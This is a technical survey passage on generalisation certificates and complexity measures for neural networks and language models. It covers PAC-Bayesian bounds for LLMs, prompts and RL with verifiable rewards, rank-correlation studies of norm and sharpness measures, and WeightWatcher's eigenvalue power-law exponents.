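Here Σ measures how far the losses on the training tokens lie from their expected values under the model's predictions. The term √(2C) is the part of the penalty due to smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the paper's estimates of the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, so the penalty is around 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

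As models grow along this path, the losses vary less and the quantisation gap shrinks. But in the example, Σ√C and the quantisation gap make up only 0.13 of the 1.8 nats, so the bound can't tighten much unless C falls as well. The paper argues that C falls because the information a model takes in from its training data grows more slowly than its number of weights. Larger models should therefore need fewer bits per weight.

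The certificates cover smoothed, quantised versions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and publicly available training data. They again apply only to newly drawn next tokens in contexts from the training data. Many developers now train on more than 20 tokens per weight, which makes C smaller and the bound tighter.

### A certificate from sparse features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The model and the autoencoder are both fixed before the evaluation. The complexity term counts the possible choices of P features from a dictionary of m, so it doesn't require a description of the weights.

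The certificate is the sum of the loss of a restricted model that uses only the chosen features, the change in loss caused by the autoencoder, a penalty for inputs that need other features, and the complexity term. The theorem assumes that some set of P features covers all but a small share of inputs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal chose the features on 6,250 sequences of web text and evaluated the bound on 70,000 others, each 32 tokens long.

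| Certified model | Features used | Loss of the restricted model | Certificate | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24,399 of 24,576 | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 16,001 of 16,384 | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

The certificates apply to the original weights, but with heavy smoothing that gives half of the probability to random guessing. They are non-vacuous only in the sense that they beat random guessing, which is a low standard. A table of overall token frequencies had a certificate of 11.3 bits in the token-level work, though on a different text collection.

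Since the model is fixed and the evaluation text is new, the ordinary held-out bound applies. It would give at most about 7.7 bits for GPT-2 Small and 7.0 for Gemma-2B. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that it is tighter, but argue that their bound explains generalisation through sparse features. Their results don't support this explanation well, because the chosen features make up 98 to 99% of the dictionary. Most of the complexity term also comes from a loose approximation. The term is almost 7 bits for GPT-2 Small, but an exact count of the ways to leave out 177 features would reduce it to about 1.4. No count is needed if the features are chosen using only the separate calibration text.

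The paper also proposes using the number of active features to flag unusual inputs. For Gemma-2B, the average number was 60 on English text, 64 on computer code and 78 on random tokens. The increase for code is only a quarter of the standard deviation on English text, so this method would miss most code inputs.

### Certificates for prompts

When a developer adapts a finished model, the bound only has to account for the complexity of the change. The smallest change is a new prompt, the instruction given to the model with each input. In 2023, Victor Akinwande and coauthors applied PAC-Bayesian bounds to prompts for image classification, using another language model's probability for each prompt as the prior. With plenty of labelled images, their certificates were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

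Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the same approach with at most 160 labelled examples. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. To tighten the prior, they first told the language model that the prompt would be about detecting hate speech, which makes suitable prompts more probable. They then searched automatically for the prompt with the lowest bound.

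The search found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which has a negative log probability of 17.4 nats under this prior. Its certificate at 90% confidence is 46.8%, and its test error is 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt with a negative log probability of 83.3 nats, a certificate above 100% and a slightly higher test error of 14.1%. Penalising improbable prompts may therefore have helped the search, although this is one comparison on one data set.

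The 46.8% needs some caution because the formula that Madras and colleagues cite gives about 61% for this prompt with 160 examples. The published value may rest on a larger sample. A held-out bound is also much tighter for a prompt written before anyone looks at the data. Their hand-written prompt had a 17.5% error rate in one run, and 160 examples would give it a held-out bound of about 26%.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

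Many developers now improve language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program rewards the model if, for example, its mathematical result is correct or its code passes the tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed the first non-vacuous certificates for models with billions of weights trained in this way. The certificates are lower limits on accuracy, the expected share of correct answers to new prompts from the training distribution.

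The model's answers are random because it draws each token according to the probabilities it has computed. The distribution of answers therefore changes with the model, but the proof needs a source of randomness that is the same for all models. Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick, in which they divide the score of each token in the vocabulary by the sampling temperature, add a separate random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and pick the token with the highest total. Each token then has the same probability as in ordinary sampling. If we draw all the random numbers in advance, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, those numbers and the model.

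For m training prompts, n answers per prompt and a model update with a description of C bits, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

The 1 in the first bracket covers the extrinsic error, which arises because the training prompts are only a sample of all possible prompts. The 1/√n covers the intrinsic error, which arises because the developer sees only n of the model's possible answers to each prompt. With 64 answers, the intrinsic term is an eighth of the extrinsic one.

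**Training, distilling and quantising.** The theorem charges only for the final update, however complicated the training was. Zhu and colleagues exploit this in three steps:

1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning, starting from the base model Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights. The teacher uses ordinary LoRA with a rank of 64.
2. They train a student that starts from the same base model but can change only 16 numbers in each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for every token. This is called on-policy distillation.
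3. They round the 3,984 numbers to five possible values and compress the result.

The update is between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long, less than a kilobyte. The student keeps 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Distillation matters because a single reward at the end of an answer gives little guidance to such a restricted model. Training the same 3,984 numbers directly by reinforcement learning gave certificates 15 points lower on average.

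The certificates hold with 95% confidence for the distilled and quantised student, not the teacher. The certified accuracies are 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. Part of the gain over the base model may come from learning the required format, since a correct answer in the wrong format can count as wrong.

The following table breaks down the gap between the student's measured accuracy and the certificate, calculated from the theorem and the published description lengths. The subsampling column shows how much of the gap arises because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on only 4,096 of the prompts. In Text-to-SQL, the model translates questions into database queries.

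| Domain | Prompts | Description (bits) | Extrinsic (points) | Intrinsic (points) | Subsampling (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

Distillation and quantisation also lower the student's accuracy by 6 to 11 points relative to the teacher's in the first three domains. In Text-to-SQL this loss is small, and the certificate is only 8 points below the teacher's accuracy.

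A held-out bound would be tighter here too. Each training run had 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 prompts. Even with several runs to choose a learning rate, most of the prompts were not used in training. Testing the student on 4,096 unused prompts would give a margin of 1.9 points, which is less than the subsampling term alone. The same test would also work for the more accurate teacher.

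The certificate is more interesting as an explanation, because it shows that less than a kilobyte of changes is enough for a large improvement that carries over to new prompts. But as with learned priors for image classifiers, whatever the starting model had already learned about mathematics or programming adds nothing to the bound's complexity term.

The proof also assumes that the base model did not depend on the prompts. Many of them come from public collections, and if Qwen3.5-4B's original training data included some of them with their answers, the certificate could be too high. A held-out bound on the same prompts would have the same problem. For some collections, "new prompts" also has a narrow meaning. The Text-to-SQL collection has about 150 questions per database, so its certificate is better evidence about new questions on the same databases than about new databases.

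### Moving to another domain

Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds apply only when users send prompts from the training distribution, and that they fail under domain shift unless labelled data from the new domain is available. The certificates also describe average accuracy on ordinary prompts, so they do not bound failures that someone provokes on purpose. Separate work on jailbreak bounds addresses those failures.

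The paper gives a second theorem for cases where labelled data from the new domain is available. The developer fixes the student before testing it on the new prompts, so the result is a held-out bound with no description-length term. "Labelled" here means that a program can check the answers. For the log loss, ordinary text from the new domain is enough, because each next token serves as the label.

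Zhu and colleagues tested each of the four students on the other three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations, the lower limit on the student's accuracy was above the base model's measured accuracy. The mathematics student did best, and its limit on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The Text-to-SQL student had the smallest penalty in its own domain, but on mathematics its limit was 4 points below the base model's accuracy, which its original certificate did not indicate.

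## Which measures track test error across many networks

A developer choosing among trained networks needs a measure that ranks them correctly by test error, even if its values are far off. Researchers test this by training many networks with different settings and comparing each measure with the generalisation gap, which is the error on test images minus the training error. Since the networks in these studies usually fit their training data almost perfectly, ranking them by gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test error.

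### Kendall's rank correlation

The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the number of pairs of networks that the measure orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ordering scores 1, a reversed ordering −1, and random values 0 on average.

Suppose a measure gives the following values for four networks.

| Network | Generalisation gap | Measure |
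|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 20 |
| B | 8 points | 50 |
| C | 12 points | 30 |
| D | 15 points | 90 |

The measure orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2, or 83% here.

A high τ can be misleading. Suppose A and B have eight layers, C and D have two, and a second measure depends only on the number of layers. If it gives deeper networks lower values, it orders the four pairs with different depths correctly and the other two at random. Its average τ is also 0.67, although it reflects only depth, which the developer already knows.

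Jiang and colleagues therefore also used a score that changes one training setting at a time. They varied seven settings, with three values each:

- the depth and width of the network,
- the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights),
- the learning rate (the size of each update),
- the batch size (the number of images per update),
- dropout (randomly switching off units during training),
- weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

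Seven settings with three values each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. For each setting, τ was computed within each group of three networks that differed only in that setting, then averaged over the groups. The final score is the average over the seven settings. In the experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have scored 0.362 over all pairs but 0.11 with one setting changed at a time.

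The second score is fairer, but the setting that differs within a group may still have changed both the measure and the gap.

### Norms, sharpness and the speed of training

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR10, repeated the experiment five times, and then ran it once on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They stopped training at a fixed loss value instead of after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in their generalisation gaps.

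The table shows scores for some of the measures. For comparison, the last row uses the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points as the measure.

| Measure | CIFAR10, all pairs | CIFAR10, one setting at a time | SVHN, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.22 |
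| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayesian bound, random noise | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Sharpness bound, worst-case noise | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Sharpness relative to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| *True gap with 2 points of noise* | *0.71* | *0.49* | *0.34* |

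The spectral complexity from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's margin bound orders only 23% of the CIFAR10 pairs correctly. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in these experiments, but the measure's product of norms usually grows with each extra layer. More dropout also reduced the gap while increasing the norms. Reversing the ordering would be right 77% of the time, but the theorem does not justify doing so, and most of the measure's information about the gap came from network depth.

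Some norms failed, but the path norm's score was positive for all seven settings. This norm is computed by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output, squaring each product, summing the squares, and taking the square root. Unlike the ordinary norm of the weights, it does not change when the developer multiplies a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number.

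The sharpness measures depend on how much noise can be added to the weights before training error exceeds 10%. A network that tolerates little noise gets a high value. The PAC-Bayesian version uses random noise, while the worst-case version searches for the most harmful change. The best measure in the table uses worst-case changes but allows large weights to change more than small ones.

These results also show that the size of a bound has little to do with how well it ranks networks. The bound with worst-case noise is always looser than the one with random noise, yet it ranks the networks better. The best measure, which scored 0.52, is only one component of a bound. When Jiang and colleagues tested the complete bound, it scored −0.06, with a score of −0.91 for changes in depth.

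Measures of the training process gave mixed results. Gradient noise is how much the suggested update to the weights varies from one batch of images to the next. It tracked the gap well on CIFAR10 but much less well on SVHN. Networks that took longer to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps (τ = −0.26), while the time from there to a loss of 0.01 was almost unrelated to the gap.

The noisy gap in the last row shows roughly how these scores compare with a test on a few hundred labelled images. For a network with an error of 20%, the error measured on 400 images has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Such a test would score around 0.71 over all pairs, compared with 0.48 for the best measure. When only one setting changes, the gaps are closer together and the noise matters more, so the best measure scores slightly higher than the test. A measure could therefore help a developer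 who has only a few hundred spare images, at least for small convolutional networks like these.

### Demanding success in every environment

A measure with a low average error can still fail consistently in some settings. Suppose a measure ranks every pair of networks correctly in 95 experimental settings and wrongly in five others. Its average error is 5%, but a developer who relied on it in one of those five settings would always pick the worse network.

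Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest part. They therefore score each measure by its highest error rate in any experimental setting, which they call an environment. A measure makes an error when it wrongly predicts whether the generalisation gap rises or falls between two experiments. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, using networks trained on CIFAR10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes.

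No measure did better than a coin flip. For each one there was at least one change in the settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction. This is a very demanding test, since a single bad environment outweighs any number of good ones, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat the result as a starting point. They went on to look at each setting separately:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures reliably predicted the effect of adding data.
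- **Width and depth.** Every measure had difficulty here, although some based on PAC-Bayesian bounds were reliable in a large share of the environments.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The last result needs careful interpretation because "norm-based" covers very different measures. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiments, the scores of such measures for changes in the learning rate ranged from −0.72 to 0.74.

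Dziugaite and colleagues do not expect a useful measure to work under every possible change. Their example is the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. It chooses the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If the classes are far apart, a short vector is enough, so its length reflects the separation between them. One valid bound is proportional to this length divided by the number of training examples.

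But if the developer doubles all the weights after training, the classifier gives the same answers while the formula's value doubles. The length is a by-product of the data and the training method and does not itself cause the error. It can still be a good predictor as long as nobody interferes with how training sets the weights. A researcher therefore has to state the range of environments in which a measure is supposed to work.

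### The 2020 prediction contest

In the studies above, researchers chose the measures and the test networks together, so they could have tuned one to suit the other. A contest at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference separated the two choices. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe the rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Participants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger gaps. The organisers ran the program on networks the participants had never seen.

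Participants could practise on two public sets of networks and see their scores on two hidden ones. The final ranking used only four further sets, on which each team had one scored submission. These networks classified flowers (102 classes), pets (37 classes), items of clothing and CIFAR10 images, and the organisers had trained some of them on randomly altered copies of the images. A measure that worked only on one architecture or data set would have been unlikely to score well.

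The final ranking used conditional mutual information instead of τ. For a pair of networks, knowing which one has the larger measure can reduce the uncertainty about which one has the larger gap. The score is that reduction as a fraction of the total uncertainty. If each network is equally likely beforehand to have the larger gap, a measure scores 0.19 if it is right for 75% of pairs and 0.53 if it is right for 90%.

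To control for the settings, the organisers grouped networks that shared settings such as depth and learning rate, and calculated the fraction from pairs within these groups. They repeated this for different choices of settings and kept the lowest result. A measure that only reflects depth scores near zero, because it cannot rank networks of equal depth. In the earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054 on such a test, about the same as a measure that orders 64% of pairs correctly. The noisy true gap scored 0.164.

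This score gives 1 both to a measure that orders every pair of networks correctly and to one that orders every pair wrongly, because the two are equally informative. That is reasonable in a search for quantities related to generalisation, but a developer also needs to know whether a higher value of the measure predicts higher or lower test error.

### The marginal-likelihood bound

Nearly all of these measures describe the weights after training. In 2020, Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed a PAC-Bayesian bound that depends only on the architecture and the training data. It is based on the functions a network computes, not on its weights.

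Let p be the probability that an untrained network, with its weights set at random as at the start of training, labels all n training examples correctly. This probability is called the marginal likelihood. It is extremely small, but larger for architectures that tend to produce functions that fit the data.

The prior is the distribution over functions that random weights produce. The posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that fit the whole training set, so the KL divergence between them is ln(1/p). Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, state the bound for two classes and for a single function drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, and again at least 1 − δ over the draw,

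−ln(1 − true error) < ( ln(1/p) + ln n + 2 ln(1/δ) ) / (n − 1)

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/p) = 1,000 nats, the right-hand side is about 0.102, which limits the true error to 9.7%. With 5,000 nats the limit is 39%.

The bound also correctly gives an error of about 50% for random labels, where there is nothing to learn. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples with two classes, and the probabilities that a random network produces each of them add up to 1. For random labels, p is therefore 2⁻ⁿ on average, and ln(1/p) is on average at least n ln 2, or 6,931 nats for n = 10,000, which puts the limit at about 50%.

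The bound should follow the learning curve, which is the fall in test error as the training set grows, because the probability p of fitting all n training examples can be calculated one example at a time. It is the probability of fitting the first example, times the probability of fitting the second among functions that fit the first, and so on. Each factor is 1 minus the average error of the remaining functions on the next example. When these errors are small, ln(1/p)/n is roughly their average over the whole learning curve. The bound therefore falls more quickly on data that the architecture can learn from fewer examples.

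Since p is far too small to measure by trying random weights, researchers estimate it using an approximation for very wide networks. As the layers get wider, the outputs of a random network approach a Gaussian process, for which formulas give the joint distribution of the outputs on all the training images. Because the estimate relies on this approximation, it isn't a strict certificate for the network of ordinary width that the developer trained.

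Zhang and Louis report that the bound ranks two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 correctly by difficulty, stays fairly close to the test errors, and reproduces the different slopes of their learning curves. It also rises steadily as the share of wrong labels in the training data increases.

Another test shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. The architecture of a fully connected network does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, so applying the same shuffle to every image should make no difference. The test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When each image was shuffled differently, which destroyed the patterns, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. A convolutional network does rely on neighbouring pixels, and applying the same shuffle to every image raised its test error from about 2% to 5% and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%.

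### Measures that move when the test error does not

Zhang and Louis contrast this bound with the measures computed from trained weights. They call many of those measures fragile, meaning that a change in training that hardly affects the test error can greatly change a measure's value or reverse its trend.

Their main example is the path norm, one of the better norms in the table above. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on FashionMNIST with training sets of 100 to 50,000 images. When they used the optimiser stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With a different optimiser, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it was between 100,000 and a million for small training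 sets and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. The test errors were similar in all three cases.

The trend with data difficulty can also reverse when the learning rate changes. As the researchers replaced more of the training labels with wrong ones, the path norm fell for SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 but rose with a learning rate of 0.1. A developer who had seen only the second case might conclude that harder data produce larger path norms.

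Zhang and Louis compared many measures using pairs of training runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. For each measure, they calculated the typical ratio between its values for the two runs in a pair. The runs covered six combinations of three architectures and two data sets. The ratios below are converted from their published scores and are medians over those combinations.

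| Measure | Typical ratio at nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayesian bound, noise relative to each weight's size | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayesian bound, same noise for every weight | 1.7 |
| Norm of all weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The last value is so large because the product magnifies small differences between layers' norms across networks. In a 50-layer network, changing each layer's norm by a factor of three to five is enough to produce it. Some of these training changes were not small, however, since the learning rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

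The PAC-Bayesian bound with the same noise for every weight is less sensitive to the optimiser than the path norm is. However, it gave almost identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, although the test errors were clearly different.

A further experiment isolates the effect of scale. Many modern networks normalise the output of each layer, so multiplying all the weights by a constant c does not change the network's answers. The gradient then shrinks by a factor of c, and the learning rate must grow by a factor of c² to keep the relative step the same. Zhang and Louis prove that a schedule of rising learning rates and changing weight decay can make the weights grow exponentially while the network computes the same function at every step as in ordinary training. In the experiments, the path norm and several PAC-Bayesian measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error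 stayed at about 10%.

They also examined the subspace compression method behind some of the tightest certificates. Its complexity term stayed almost constant as the training set grew, and the compressed network's training error was large and close to its test error. Much of the bound therefore reflects how badly compression damaged the network. A nearly constant complexity term is perhaps unsurprising when the developer fixes the number of trainable values in advance, but it means the term is a poor measure of how hard the data are.

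### What defenders of the other measures can reply

The choice of optimiser and learning rate affects how well a network generalises, so a measure should be able to reflect it. The marginal-likelihood bound gives the same value to every network with the same architecture and training data, so in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues it could not have ordered two networks that differed only in batch size, learning rate or optimiser. The bound is stable partly because it does not reflect these differences, which a developer choosing among training runs wants to know about.

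Zhang and Louis accept this. They object only to measures that change when the predictions and test error stay nearly the same, and they use the marginal-likelihood bound for comparison without claiming that it explains everything. They also acknowledge that the Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, the way training changes a network's internal representation of its inputs. This omission matters most where ordinary networks outperform infinitely wide ones.

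Another reply is that better-designed measures already remove the arbitrary effects of scale. Zhang and Louis respond that they still found reversals in normalised measures, but their own table gives the original reply some support. The PAC-Bayesian bound with noise relative to each weight varied by only 9%, and the best measure in Jiang and colleagues' study also used changes relative to the size of each weight. Low variation alone doesn't make a measure good, because the number of weights doesn't vary at all and predicts the gap badly. But relative noise did reasonably well in both kinds of test, which makes it a better candidate than the raw norms.

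### From a ranking to an error estimate

A developer cannot tell how many mistakes a network will make from even the best of these rankings. Estimating the error from a measure would require other networks with known test errors, trained in much the same way. If the new network came from a different optimiser and its path norm had shifted by several orders of magnitude, the estimate would be meaningless. Unlike a generalisation bound, a correlation also gives no probability that the estimate holds for the next network. A later section covers a theorem, prompted by the study of Jiang and colleagues, that limits how far tighter bounds could fill this gap.

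Most of the measures also require the training data. Sharpness depends on the training error after adding noise to the weights, margins depend on the network's outputs on the training examples, and the marginal likelihood is the probability of fitting those examples. Someone who downloads a network without its data can calculate only quantities such as norms and the number of weights.

All these studies also measured the gap on test images that resembled the training images. A measure has a single value for a given network and training set, so it can't be a good estimate of two very different errors, such as the cat-and-dog network's errors on photographs with a red corner pixel and on those with a yellow one. A later section covers experiments on whether sharpness can still help to rank networks on changed data.

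## Predicting accuracy from the weights alone

A trained network often comes without its training data or a test set, so its accuracy may have to be predicted from its weights. Many norms of the weights ranked networks badly in the comparisons above, but researchers have tried two other methods. One examines the distribution of each layer's eigenvalues, and the other trains a second model on thousands of networks whose accuracies are known.

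### Fitting a power law to each layer

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed the eigenvalue method, and a free tool called WeightWatcher carries it out in four steps.

1. Take a layer's weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M. A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters gives nine such matrices, one for each position in the filter.
2. Compute the M-by-M correlation matrix X = WᵀW/N and its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue λ is the squared factor by which W stretches inputs in one particular direction, divided by N.
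3. Fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues, so that the density of eigenvalues above some starting point λ_min is proportional to λ^(−α). The tool tries many starting points, estimates the exponent α for each, and keeps the one where the fitted curve lies closest to the data.
4. Average α over all the layers.

For a tail with no upper limit, the usual estimate of α is 1 plus the reciprocal of the average of ln(λ/λ_min) over the tail. If that average is 0.5, then α = 3. With α = 2, the density falls by a factor of 4 each time the eigenvalue doubles, and with α = 6 it falls by a factor of 64. A small exponent therefore means the layer has some very large eigenvalues.

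If an untrained layer's weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and N = 4M, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25, with sharp edges at both ends. Eigenvalues far above 2.25 must come from training.

Multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't change α, so α avoids one of the problems with norms. But rescaling a single ReLU unit can change α even though the network's outputs stay the same.

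*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) compares published networks mostly by a weighted exponent. This is the average over layers of α times the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue, so it depends on both the shape and the scale of the weights. Smaller values should mean better networks.

### What theory stands behind the exponent

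Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation originally described what trained networks look like. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) summarises its six phases. A layer starts out random, then a few large eigenvalues separate from the rest, and eventually the whole upper part of the distribution follows a power law. In the last phase, too much regularisation destroys most of the layer's information.

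The explanation is an analogy with physics, where power laws often appear in systems whose parts are correlated over many distances. A well-trained layer should have learned correlations in the data at many scales. Martin and colleagues mention several mechanisms that could produce power laws in networks and doubt that any one of them explains every case.

Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, try to derive the measures from a model of learning. SETOL stands for "semi-empirical theory of learning", and the theory is semi-empirical because it takes the measured eigenvalues of a trained network as input. It approximates the network's accuracy as a product of one quality term per layer. It calculates each term using a textbook model from statistical physics in which a "student" learns to imitate a "teacher", with matrices in place of the usual vectors. This leads to an integral over random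 matrices, which for large matrices depends only on their eigenvalues. In a special case they call ideal learning, the result gives the weighted exponent.

The older theory associates ideal learning with α = 2. SETOL adds a second condition, that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1 once the matrix is suitably normalised. Martin and Hinrichs report that the two conditions agree well on a small three-layer network and on large published ones. Layers with α below 2 may be slightly overfitted.

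The derivation does not prove that a network with a given exponent will have a given accuracy. It treats layers separately, uses a linear model of learning, and adopts the new condition as a simplifying assumption. Unlike a generalisation bound, it does not limit the probability that its prediction is wrong. Even if α = 2 identified layers that have learned all they can from their training data, accuracy would still depend on the task. For example, if a fifth of the test labels are random, the error rate will be high even when every layer is ideal.

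There is also some dispute about whether the power laws exist. Martin and Hinrichs cite a study that found none in network weights, and suggest that it did not estimate the exponent and the start of the tail together. They acknowledge that the tail can be hard to fit, because two different starting points sometimes fit almost equally well.

### Hundreds of published networks

Martin and colleagues compared their measures with the published test accuracies of image classifiers, without using any training or test data themselves. The table gives their results for four series of ImageNet networks. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit to the measure, and τ is Kendall's rank correlation, with the sign chosen so that 1 means a perfect ranking.

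| Series | Networks | R², spectral norm (log) | R², weighted exponent | τ, weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These scores are high, but the networks within each series are similar. The five ResNets differ mainly in depth, and accuracy rises with depth, so counting the layers would also rank them perfectly. The spectral norm does about as well as the weighted exponent in the two smallest comparisons of other architectures, VGG and DenseNet.

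A broader analysis covered about 200 networks across 27 combinations of architecture and data set. For the weighted exponent, R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.98, with a median of 0.74. The median was 0.69 for the Frobenius norm and 0.65 for the spectral norm, so the power-law fit improved only modestly on ordinary norms. The weighted exponent's lowest R² came from ResNets trained to recognise bird species, for which the Frobenius norm reached 0.94. Martin and colleagues removed two outliers after looking at the plots, along with one whole series in which the norms showed no trend. This selection probably makes the overall results somewhat better than they would be for an arbitrary new series.

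The weighted exponent has a different weakness on language models. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT2-small have the same architecture, but GPT2-small was trained on more and better text. The weighted exponent is 7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT2-small, which wrongly ranks GPT as the better model. Some layers of GPT have unusually small largest eigenvalues, and these pull its weighted average down. The plain exponents rank the two models correctly, since they reach 12 in GPT and stay below about 6 in GPT2-small.

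Among the larger GPT2 models, however, the weighted exponent is the more useful measure. It falls from 9.7 to 7.7 to 7.2 as the models grow, as it should, while the plain average hardly changes (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). Martin and colleagues therefore recommend the plain average for telling badly trained networks from good ones, and the weighted one for comparing good ones. Someone with only the weights has to know whether the networks are well trained before choosing a measure.

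Yang, Theisen and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, extended this work to more language models in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022). They point out that ranking networks by generalisation gap may not help in choosing a language model. Suppose one model has a training error of 20% and a gap of 5 points, and another has a training error of 2% and a gap of 8 points. The first has the smaller gap, but its test error is 25%, against 10% for the second. When training errors vary this much, a useful measure has to track test performance itself.

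### A measure that works within groups and fails across them

The average exponent can rank similar networks correctly and still fail on a mixed collection. Suppose three shallow networks have exponents of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 and accuracies of 84, 82 and 80%, and three deep ones have exponents of 4.5, 5 and 5.5 and accuracies of 94, 92 and 90%. Within each group, a smaller exponent means higher accuracy. But every deep network has both a larger exponent and a higher accuracy than every shallow one, so the measure wrongly orders all nine pairs of one deep and one shallow network, and τ for the whole collection is −0.2. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

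In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found this pattern in about 150 of the public networks from the 2020 prediction contest. The contest organisers had divided these networks into groups. The networks in each group had the same depth and differed mainly in batch size, dropout and weight decay. The table gives the average within-group τ, which is positive when smaller values of the measure go with higher accuracy.

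| Measure | CIFAR10 networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average exponent | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Spectral norm (log) | −0.61 | −0.36 |
| Weighted exponent | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| Distance between the tail and the fitted power law | 0.22 | 0.66 |

In all ten groups, networks with smaller average exponents tended to be more accurate, as expected. When Martin and Mahoney combined the SVHN groups, however, larger exponents went with higher accuracy. More accurate networks had larger spectral norms within groups, contrary to what the norm-based bounds would suggest, but smaller ones across all the SVHN networks. Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale, measured by the norm, mostly reflects large changes to the architecture, while shape, measured by the exponent, reflects finer changes to the training settings.

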